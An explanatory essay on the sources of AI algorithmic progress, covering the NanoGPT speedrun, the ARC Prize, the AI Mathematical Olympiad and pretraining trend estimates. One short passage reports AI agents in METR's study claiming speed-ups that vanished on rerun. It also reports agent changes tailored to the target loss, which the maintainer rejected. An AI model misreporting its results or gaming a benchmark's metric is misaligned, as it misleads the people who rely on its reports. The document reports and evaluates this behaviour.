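Muon treats a layer's weights as a single matrix, and its update at each training step is also a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, called a singular value. In an ordinary update, a few patterns tend to be far stronger than the rest, so the layer changes mainly in those few ways. Muon averages recent gradients, much as AdamW does, and then gives all the patterns in the result about the same strength. If the averaged gradient is G = U S Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths, the update is U Vᵀ.

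Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies a formula five times that needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. Each round changes a pattern's strength x as follows:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Strengths of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 come out as 0.68, 0.71 and 0.70. A pattern that was 90 times weaker than another now has about as much influence on the update. Jordan's team chose coefficients that raise weak patterns quickly, even though the results don't settle at exactly 1, because it had found that the remaining unevenness hardly mattered.

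Muon was only partly new. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had proposed its method of evening out the strengths in a draft paper, as a way to compute the older optimizer Shampoo. Jordan's team worked out many of the details in a different speedrun, on a small set of images called CIFAR-10. Developers outside the contest have since used Muon for GLM-4.5, another Chinese model, as well as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and PyTorch now includes it as a standard optimizer.

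Adopting FlexAttention, a tool that PyTorch's developers had just released, saved a larger share of the time than Muon had. FlexAttention lets a programmer specify which earlier tokens each token is compared with, and efficiently skips the other comparisons. The entrant used it to switch from full attention within blocks of 1,024 tokens to selective attention over a stream of about 64,000. METR describes the contribution as essentially a migration to the new tool, though the tool itself was sophisticated.

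Record 18 cut the time by 4.8% by changing a single number, the cap on the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, from 30 to 15. The model squashes the scores to keep them under this cap before turning them into probabilities, a technique the entrants had taken from Google's Gemma 2 model. A raw score of 20 becomes 17.5 with a cap of 30 and 13.1 with a cap of 15, so the model can't be as confident with the lower cap.

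Paired-head attention came a year later and cut the time by 3.1%. Transformers run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each is normally independent. Paired-head attention groups neighbouring heads into pairs, so that each head can also look up its partner's version of the information. METR found no clear precedent for it. The contributor told METR that it was one of about 30 ideas tried over roughly three days of a Christmas break, and that nearly all of them failed.

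Among these four records, a borrowed tool reduced training time more than a new optimizer did, and a changed setting reduced it more than a new form of attention did. Four other records could easily give a different impression, so it is better to look at all 77.

### Where the ideas came from

METR attributes 55% of the progress to imported ideas and only 14% to invented ones. It also graded each record by depth, or how non-obvious the idea was. A software upgrade counts as shallow, and a carefully designed schedule for changing the batch size during training counts as moderate. Muon counts as a breakthrough because other developers adopted it widely. Shallow and moderate changes made training about 21 times faster, which is 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs supplied the remaining factor of 1.5.

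The share for invention depends heavily on how Muon is classified. Its first version gave a factor of 1.26, about half of the invented share. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slightly higher factor of 1.35. Muon draws on work by Bernstein and Newhouse and on the image speedrun, so one could reasonably call it adapted, which would reduce invention to about 7% of the total. METR also did not count as invented two later records that only improved Muon or divided its extra work among the GPUs. Crediting these to invention because they depended on Muon would raise the share to about 21%. Under either count, invention inside the race contributed much less than borrowing.

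However, the early and later records differed greatly, which an average over the whole period doesn't show. The first 20 records, up to January 2025, made training 15 times faster, mostly by updating a codebase modelled on a 2019 system. For instance, contributors added an already published technique for keeping attention scores in a stable range. The next 57 records made training about twice as fast again. METR classed a third of these as invented, compared with only Muon among the first 20. I estimate from METR's factors that the invented records supplied roughly a third of the later gain.

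Running out of research to borrow would be enough to produce this pattern. The early entrants could draw on five years of other people's work, and once they had used the best of it, they had to come up with more of their own ideas.

### Less arithmetic, or the same arithmetic faster

A rough calculation from Jordan's figures suggests that nearly all of the speed-up came from needing fewer FLOPs. Karpathy's 45-minute run processed 10 billion tokens, and the three-minute record of January 2025 processed 0.73 billion. The models were about the same size, so training on 14 times fewer tokens accounts for all but a factor of about 1.1 of the 15-fold speed-up.

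Hans Gundlach, who led the study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, similarly estimates that almost all of the gain across the whole contest between 2024 and 2026 came from doing less arithmetic, and that faster execution contributed a speedup of only about 1.1 times. The FLOP counts behind this are estimates, but the token counts support the same conclusion.

That 1.1 is a net figure and understates how much systems work the entrants did. Three records from late 2024 came from dividing Muon's extra work among the GPUs, upgrading PyTorch and storing intermediate results in a less precise format, all of which left the model's own arithmetic unchanged. Together they made training 1.33 times faster. For the net effect to be only 1.1, other changes must have made the arithmetic run more slowly. Muon is an obvious example, since the first of those three records removed overhead that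 Muon had introduced. Some of the engineering was therefore needed just to get the benefit of the new methods.

So the speedrun's progress was mostly shallow and also mostly algorithmic. "Shallow" describes how hard an idea was to think of, while "algorithmic", in the economists' sense, describes its effect on the amount of computation. Lowering the cap from 30 to 15 took no great insight, but an economist would count it as algorithmic progress. It doesn't make a training step any faster, so it must have saved time by reducing the number of steps. Record 59 took real skill but wasn't algorithmic in this sense. It merged several operations into one piece of specialised GPU code, which saved 2.1% of the time without removing any of the model's arithmetic.

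The annual rate of progress depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in 22 months works out to 6.6-fold a year, but that rate would credit the entrants with research others had published since 2019. Gundlach and another researcher, Parker Whitfill, instead measured progress from the original GPT-2. According to METR, both found that the arithmetic needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

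Whitfill's total looks much larger than the speedrun's. It implies that training a model like GPT-2 became 707 times faster on the same hardware between 2019 and 2026. This figure includes faster execution from lower-precision numbers and FlashAttention. If the amount of arithmetic needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year for seven years, it fell 27- to 41-fold in total, which leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for faster execution. On a logarithmic scale, faster execution would then account for between two-fifths and half of the progress.

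The two findings are compatible because their baselines differ. Karpathy's 2024 code already used low-precision numbers and fast attention, so the speedrun's measured improvement excludes the gains from them. Faster execution mattered a great deal between 2019 and 2024 and much less afterwards, at least for a model this small on eight GPUs.

Some of the gains carried over to larger models. In October 2024, Jordan scaled the speedrun's method up to 1.5 billion weights and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the speedup on the small model, which was then training about 3.5 times faster than its baseline. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat the largest GPT-2 for about $73, as Willison (2026) reports, and many of the latest improvements had come from the speedrun. OpenAI's original run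 had cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much, though cheaper hardware explains part of the difference.

### What a 1% improvement costs

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human labour the records had taken. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who had set 25 of the 82 records to April 2026, and asked them about six in particular:

| Change | Time saved | Hours of work | Hours per 1% |
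|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing each token's representation with the previous one's | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| A more accurate version of Muon's formula | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| A more selective form of weight decay | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the batch size during training | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| Training the model to predict several tokens ahead | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| Paired-head attention | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

The six records took 142 hours of work and saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up to match the contributors' reports. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost of each 1% to $2,500. The rate stayed steady while the record fell from three minutes to about one and a half, although one would expect improvements to become harder to find.

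These estimates probably leave out a lot of work. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the speedrun in general. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, roughly as much as the direct work. METR doesn't count the labour of outside researchers whose papers the entrants used, either.

METR found that invented changes took about eight times as much labour per 1% improvement as imported ones, roughly 16 hours against 2. Inventing plausibly does take more labour, since an importer starts with an idea that already works. But the eightfold figure comes from the language model's estimates, which matched the contributors' own only weakly. The model was also told that invented techniques require more exploration than imported ones, which may have produced part of the difference. Paired-head attention, the clearest invention among the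 six, took less labour per 1% than the average.

Computing power was a much smaller expense. Each of the two contributors had spent around $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, some of it a sponsor's money, and usually tested ideas on a single GPU. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." This is good evidence about a race in which a full run takes a couple of minutes, but weak evidence about projects in which a single test can cost millions of dollars.

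### AI agents as contestants

AI agents were not much help in the speedrun in 2025, though agents that can propose and test ideas might speed it up if ideas are the bottleneck. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) gave agents the code of one record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints about what the human entrants had done.

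By March 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each working with a person. Together, these records made training about 4% faster. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, although one agent found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code was silently ignoring one of the settings. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much the human partners contributed.

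METR's July study was a more controlled test. METR gave six models up to five days each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds without human help, with a budget of up to $10,000 per model for the model and GPU time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported progress that disappeared when METR reran their code, because they had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%. The comparison somewhat understates the models' performance, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its set-up used GPUs inefficiently.

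The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain by giving the final stage of training a larger share of the steps. The maintainer rejected changes tailored too closely to the target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of it.

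Other automated systems did better around the same time. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's system cut the best time by 2.8%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5.

Agents have done best against humans on a separate optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds and fixes the model and data. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks in which agents carried out about 10,000 runs. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. It relied heavily on optimizer variants that human entrants had recently published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

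Prime Intellect then tested 18 models without internet access, so they couldn't read other entrants' latest work. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, gives the results. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim by then was 2,600:

| Model | Steps needed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
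| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had been the best models in METR's study, so models improved a lot within months. The table shows each model's best run, and two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day. That difference is enough to change the order of some adjacent models, but far too small to explain Fable 5's lead.

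According to Prime Intellect, the models had similar ideas and differed mainly in how well they ran experiments. The best ones repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping, and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the system had changed. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that hurt performance individually but improved it together, which testing one change at a time would have missed. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. On this track, engineering alone recovered four-fifths of the human entrants' gains, which came from both engineering and invention.

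### From 39.9 seconds to 6.7

Between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, no record cut the time by more than about 8%. The next two records cut it far more. The first took the time from 67.56 seconds to 39.9 by combining at least six changes, including a new set of optimizers, a shallower network and lower precision, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The second, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), had one central idea and reduced the time to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional cut than all the previous records since the start of 2025 combined.

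An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Brunborg used the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram in 37 billion tokens of training text. When the model reaches a sequence that appears in the table, it receives the most common next tokens as hints, and it learns during training how much weight to give them. For example, the table can supply "bleed" after "If you prick us, do we not".

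The hints help because a language model learns little from a passage it has seen only once or twice. On a few rare passages, including extracts from *Moby-Dick* and the Bible, a model without hints had a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss was 0.03 to 0.19, equivalent to a probability of 83% to 97%. Most of the overall gain came from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and birthday wishes.

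This record accounts for about 30% of the roughly 400-fold speed-up since 2024, so its classification matters most. Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest techniques in language modelling, and other researchers had already given models text to look up. Building such a table quickly and teaching a small model to use it within seconds may still count as an invention. Adding the record to METR's 77 raises the share of progress from invention from 14% to 43% if it is classed as invented, but lowers it to 9% if it is classed as adapted.

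The 6.7-second gain is also harder to interpret. The table draws on nearly four times as much text as Karpathy's original run, so the gain comes partly from extra data, which the contest was expected to hold fixed. Training finishes sooner because the model has less to memorise. A larger model trained for longer would have memorised more of those phrases anyway, so it might benefit less.

METR's constant rate of 16 hours for each successive 1% improvement did not predict a jump this large. At that rate, going from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 would take about 2,800 hours, while METR estimates that all the records up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours.

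## The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad

Speedrun entrants compete to use less computing time in training. The ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad instead limit the computing an entry can use while it answers the test questions. Both run on Kaggle, where each entry works offline on a fixed set of GPUs for a fixed number of hours, so entrants can't use a larger commercial model or add hardware. They can still use as much computing as they like for training beforehand.

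The ARC Prize's organisers also say they are looking for new ideas, and one of the contest's stated goals is to get more researchers to explore them. In 2025, the best paper earned $50,000 and the top score $25,000 (ARC Prize, 2025). Novel methods should therefore have a better chance here than in most Kaggle contests.

### An ARC puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a puzzle typically has three example pairs, the grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the solver gets two attempts.

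In one of the public practice puzzles, each input is a three-by-three grid with some cells in one colour and the rest black. The output is a nine-by-nine grid made up of nine blocks the size of the input, one for each input cell. The block for a coloured cell is a copy of the whole input, and the block for a black cell is entirely black. An input with coloured cells only in the top-left corner and the centre produces two copies of itself, one in the top-left block and one in the middle block.

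Every ARC puzzle has a different rule, so memorising rules doesn't help. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as counting or recognising an object. ARC-AGI-2, the harder set introduced in 2025, usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle. At least two members of the public solved each of its puzzles without training.

### From program search to synthetic puzzles

Most of the leading entries in the first Kaggle contest, in 2020, searched for a program. Their makers wrote a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it or swapping two colours. The software tried chains of these operations on the example inputs and kept any chain that reproduced all the example outputs. The number of chains grows very quickly with length. With 100 operations, there are a million chains of three and 100 million of four. No chain will work if the rule needs an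 operation missing from the library. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes only gradual improvement over the next several years.

The 2024 winners, the ARChitects, used test-time training. A network's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but in test-time training the program briefly trains the network on the new puzzle's example pairs before answering. Three pairs are very little to learn from, so entrants augment them. Four rotations, each with and without a mirror image, turn three pairs into 24, and recolouring each of those in ten ways gives 240. The program can also answer several altered versions of the test grid, undo the alterations and choose the most common answer.

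Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top scores in both 2024 and 2025. It is the best candidate for a new method among the winning ARC entries, but researchers had earlier adjusted image classifiers to individual test images in a similar way, so the entrants probably adapted an existing idea rather than inventing one.

Two NVIDIA researchers, competing as NVARC, won in 2025 with a score of 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, at $0.20 a puzzle. They started from the ARChitects' method and added many synthetic training puzzles and parts of a newer model. NVIDIA says the main model was fine-tuned and has 4 billion weights, which is small for a language model.

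The ARChitects themselves came second with 16.53%. They had switched to a different kind of language model that handles the grid in two dimensions and repeatedly revises its own answer. The previous year's method with more data beat this new architecture by 7.5 points. Nobody has published a version of the new architecture trained on NVARC's puzzles, so the result doesn't show which design is better.

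Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program-search system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's solution, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Ensembling seems to have helped here too, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the leaderboard puzzles may differ from the ones on which NVARC scored 24.03%.

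### Taking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model apart

In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model had only 27 million weights and reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Sapient attributed the score to the model's brain-inspired architecture, in which a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module take turns updating a shared internal state. The paper drew millions of views on social media.

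ARC Prize's organisers tested HRM on hidden puzzles, then removed or replaced parts of the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a verified score of 32%, at $1.48 a puzzle. HRM had scored 41% on the public puzzles. Some drop is normal because the two sets weren't matched for difficulty, and this one was on the high side, but a model that had only memorised the public set would have scored far lower. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

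The ablations used the public puzzles, on which the full model had scored 41%:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size instead of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| One refinement of the answer instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Fixed number of passes instead of a learned decision to stop | A few points lower |
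| Training on the evaluation puzzles' examples only | 31% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within about 4 points of the best score |

HRM's hierarchy, which Sapient had presented as the main idea, contributed little. Even HRM's 5-point lead over the transformer may overstate the benefit, because the organisers hadn't tuned the transformer and HRM used more compute. When each model made only one pass, the two performed about equally.

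Much more of the score came from a loop around the model. HRM produces an answer, then feeds its output back in to refine the answer, up to 16 times. The loop helps mainly during training. A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one when answering still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points. The loop wasn't new either, since the organisers note that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that also passes its output through the same network repeatedly.

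The training data explain most of the rest. Sapient had trained HRM on 960 puzzles, including the 400 evaluation puzzles. The model saw only the example pairs from those 400, never the test answers, so this isn't cheating. Removing the other 560 puzzles lowered its score by just 10 points, so HRM was in effect mostly doing test-time training. It receives a code number for each puzzle instead of the examples and has to learn during training what each number means, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number it hasn't seen.

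CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is an even more extreme system. It has 76,000 weights, which start from random values on every puzzle, and it learns from no other puzzles. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer GPU.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau then simplified HRM. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single network that alternately updates a set of working notes and its current answer. It has 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It won the 2025 paper prize. TRM outperformed HRM without the two-module design, the supposed breakthrough, although it also changed how the network learned.

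Roye-Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, compared a single answer from TRM with its full procedure, which takes a vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. Voting added about 11 percentage points. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched TRM with a small transformer that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one GPU. It writes out each grid as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. So the refinement loop, which was so valuable in HRM, may be unnecessary in a different design. All these small models are trained on the examples of the puzzles they are about to solve.

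### Winning a mathematics contest with data

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad, which gives entrants new problems in the style of school olympiads, each with a whole-number answer. In the second contest, which ended in 2025, an entry had five hours on four modest GPUs to solve 50 hidden problems, an average of six minutes each.

NemoSkills, a team from NVIDIA, won by solving 34 problems. It collected 540,000 existing problems, used large open reasoning models to write solutions, and kept 3.2 million solutions whose final answers were correct. It then trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 2.2 million of them. The training used 512 GPUs for 48 hours and was the most expensive run among that year's Kaggle winners. The team also trained the model to write short programs and use their results, which helps with long calculations.

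The 48 hours of training took 24,576 GPU-hours, compared with 20 for answering the questions. Capping the compute for answering hardly limits the total, but it encourages entrants to move work from the test to the training run, where a small model can learn to imitate the long solutions of a much larger one.

A time limit also rewards systems work. The team stored the weights with lower precision and used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. A program that runs twice as fast can attempt each problem twice as many times, and the most common answer becomes more reliable as the number of attempts grows. Faster code only saved time in the speedrun, but here it could add correct answers, even though neither change is meant to make the model better at mathematics.

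### From 24% to 91% in a year

At the end of 2025, commercial models outscored NVARC on ARC-AGI-2 but cost far more to run. The best verified result came from Poetiq, a company that built a harness for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A harness is the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and next steps. Poetiq's harness had the model criticise and revise its answers, which raised the score from 31% to 54% and multiplied the cost by 38.

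ARC Prize concluded that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy, but that matching human efficiency would still take new ideas. The 2026 contest tested the claim about accuracy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists the target as 85% on the private puzzles within Kaggle's limits. Four teams passed it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

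| System | When | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, contest winner | Late 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | Late 2026 | 91.25% | About $0.42 at most |

The last drawback comes from the contest's budget, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits to $50 for 120 puzzles for Kaggle entries. Systems without a spending cap reached high scores first. The Decoder, a technology news site, described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated when its successor came out in March 2026, and credited much of this to harnesses. The capped entries were therefore about eight months behind.

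One high-scoring entry shows how they caught up. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open Qwen model of 176 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 352 gigabytes of memory, but the contest's four GPUs have only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's experts (sections that each handle only part of the input) and stored the rest at three bits per weight. At that precision, even the full model would need only 66 gigabytes. Further training then helped the compressed model imitate the original.

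To solve puzzles, the entry uses several agents that independently write and test programs, and another agent that then inspects and revises their answers. This is close to the program search of 2020, except that a language model now proposes programs instead of the software trying every chain of operations. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. By the narrow definition of novelty, most of these components are engineering, and the largest, the Qwen model, came from outside the contest.

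Faisal reports that a 76-million-weight model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is far below 91%, which gives some idea of how much pretrained models matter. But it is well above the 8% that TRM scored on the public puzzles a year earlier, so methods that don't use a large pretrained model were improving quickly too.

Some of the pretrained models' advantage may come from training on similar puzzles. Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of digits, and when the organisers tested Gemini 3, it correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta without being given the colour code. Chollet and colleagues consider this strong evidence that its training data included ARC data. They think such training helps models solve the private puzzles, which resemble the public ones, but can't estimate how much.

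### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, introduced in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first try. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

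Verified scores for frontier models on the hidden games were 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led. By December they looked like this:

| System | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost at about $26,100 for the 62.7% run with the standard harness and about $18,800 for the 99.9% run with the adapter.

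How much of the gain comes from the new model and how much from the adapter depends on which is added first. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra adds 55 points, and the adapter then adds another 37. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes adding the same two features, preserved reasoning and compressed histories, to the older model. If they tripled its 7.8% score on the hidden games, they added only about 16 points there, which leaves 77 for the new model. The features add more to the new model because a good memory helps more when a model can already work out the rules.

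Outside developers have reported even larger gains from harnesses. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score rises from 13.3% to 85.1% on the 25 public games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its systems raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. These figures deserve some caution because developers can study the public games while they build a harness. The two set-ups in the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison also had different budgets, and Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result.

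Contest entrants can't use any of these commercial models, but the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness and lower than Claude Fable 5.2. Frieder gives the contest's limit as nine hours on a single GPU. If that GPU rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $18, roughly a thousandth of the cost of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score. The hidden games were different, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference in cost.

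Tufa Labs had also led the contest in June, with a 27-billion-weight Qwen model that played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team credited its gains by then to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image. The team's hand-built tools made the results worse. The third-placed entrant had written a framework that generates several possible moves and chooses among them, but got its best score with the framework switched off entirely. Simple ways of giving a model its own history seem to help a great deal on these games, but elaborate tools for playing them may not.

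## Language-model pretraining with its improvements removed one at a time

Several of the strongest entries in the ARC Prize and the AI Mathematical Olympiad started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had pretrained. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. No contest covers pretraining at the scale of the leading companies, because a single run can cost millions of dollars. Researchers have instead tried to work out where the gains came from, first by fitting a trend to published results and then by retraining small models with individual improvements removed.

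### A trend fitted to 231 models

Ho and colleagues gathered results for about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, and 231 of them came with enough detail to use. The models had all tried to predict the text of Wikipedia articles or of the Penn Treebank, an older collection made up largely of newspaper articles. Later models had lower losses, but they were also much larger, so the team needed a way to separate better algorithms from more compute. It started from a scaling law:

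L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. The team then added time to the formula by multiplying N and D by factors that grow at a constant rate. A model from 2020 therefore counts as larger and as trained on more text than a 2015 model with the same N and D.

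In the fitted equation, the third term falls with D to the power 0.040, and with time at a rate of 0.036 a year. A year of progress therefore lowers it as much as multiplying the amount of text by e^(0.036/0.040), or about 2.5. The equivalent factor for model size is e^(0.004/0.068), or about 1.06. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two factors multiply to about 2.6 a year, which halves the compute needed every 8.7 months. The team's headline median estimate is 8.4 months. That is close to the nine-month halving time estimated for image recognition and faster than the 1.6- to 1.7-fold annual gain in the NanoGPT speedrun.

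The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which implies a total gain over nine years of between about 190 and 17 million times. The abstract of the published version gives an even wider range, 2 to 22 months, even though it is only a 90% interval. The data also cannot show whether models became better at using text or at using their weights, because neither annual rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own.

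Taking their central estimate at face value, Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute in the largest training runs grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined improvement. Their Shapley calculation puts compute's share at 60% to 95%, depending on which models they compare. Algorithms account for 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. They also warn that nothing in their dataset directly shows a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one.

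### Why the trend may be biased

The formula assumes that every company and university has equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most text, the formula overestimates the effect of text and underestimates algorithmic progress, because it counts some of the algorithms' effect as an effect of the extra text. But developers with better algorithms might use less text because they need less to beat their rivals. The formula would then underestimate the effect of text and overestimate algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the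 method's estimates were 16.5% when better algorithms went with more text and 93% when they went with less. These estimates depend heavily on how much developers differ.

Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, loss falls as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.37, about nine times the 0.04 in the fitted trend. The annual rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill estimates as a first pass that progress was nine times slower. Compute needs would then halve about every six years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of compute in their data, over which steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike.

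One of the original study's lead authors concedes in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection is potentially "devastating", but still thinks progress is probably several-fold a year because other methods and AI companies' own statements suggest the same. Most of the other estimates also rely on published results, however, so they could share the bias. Experiments in which researchers choose the algorithm and the compute themselves avoid it.

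### Small changes that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind by swapping components in a transformer with 3.6 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as the smallest GPT-2. Each gain below is the factor by which the newer component cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 0.5%.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
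|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block of layers | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two older schedules | Under 1.05 |

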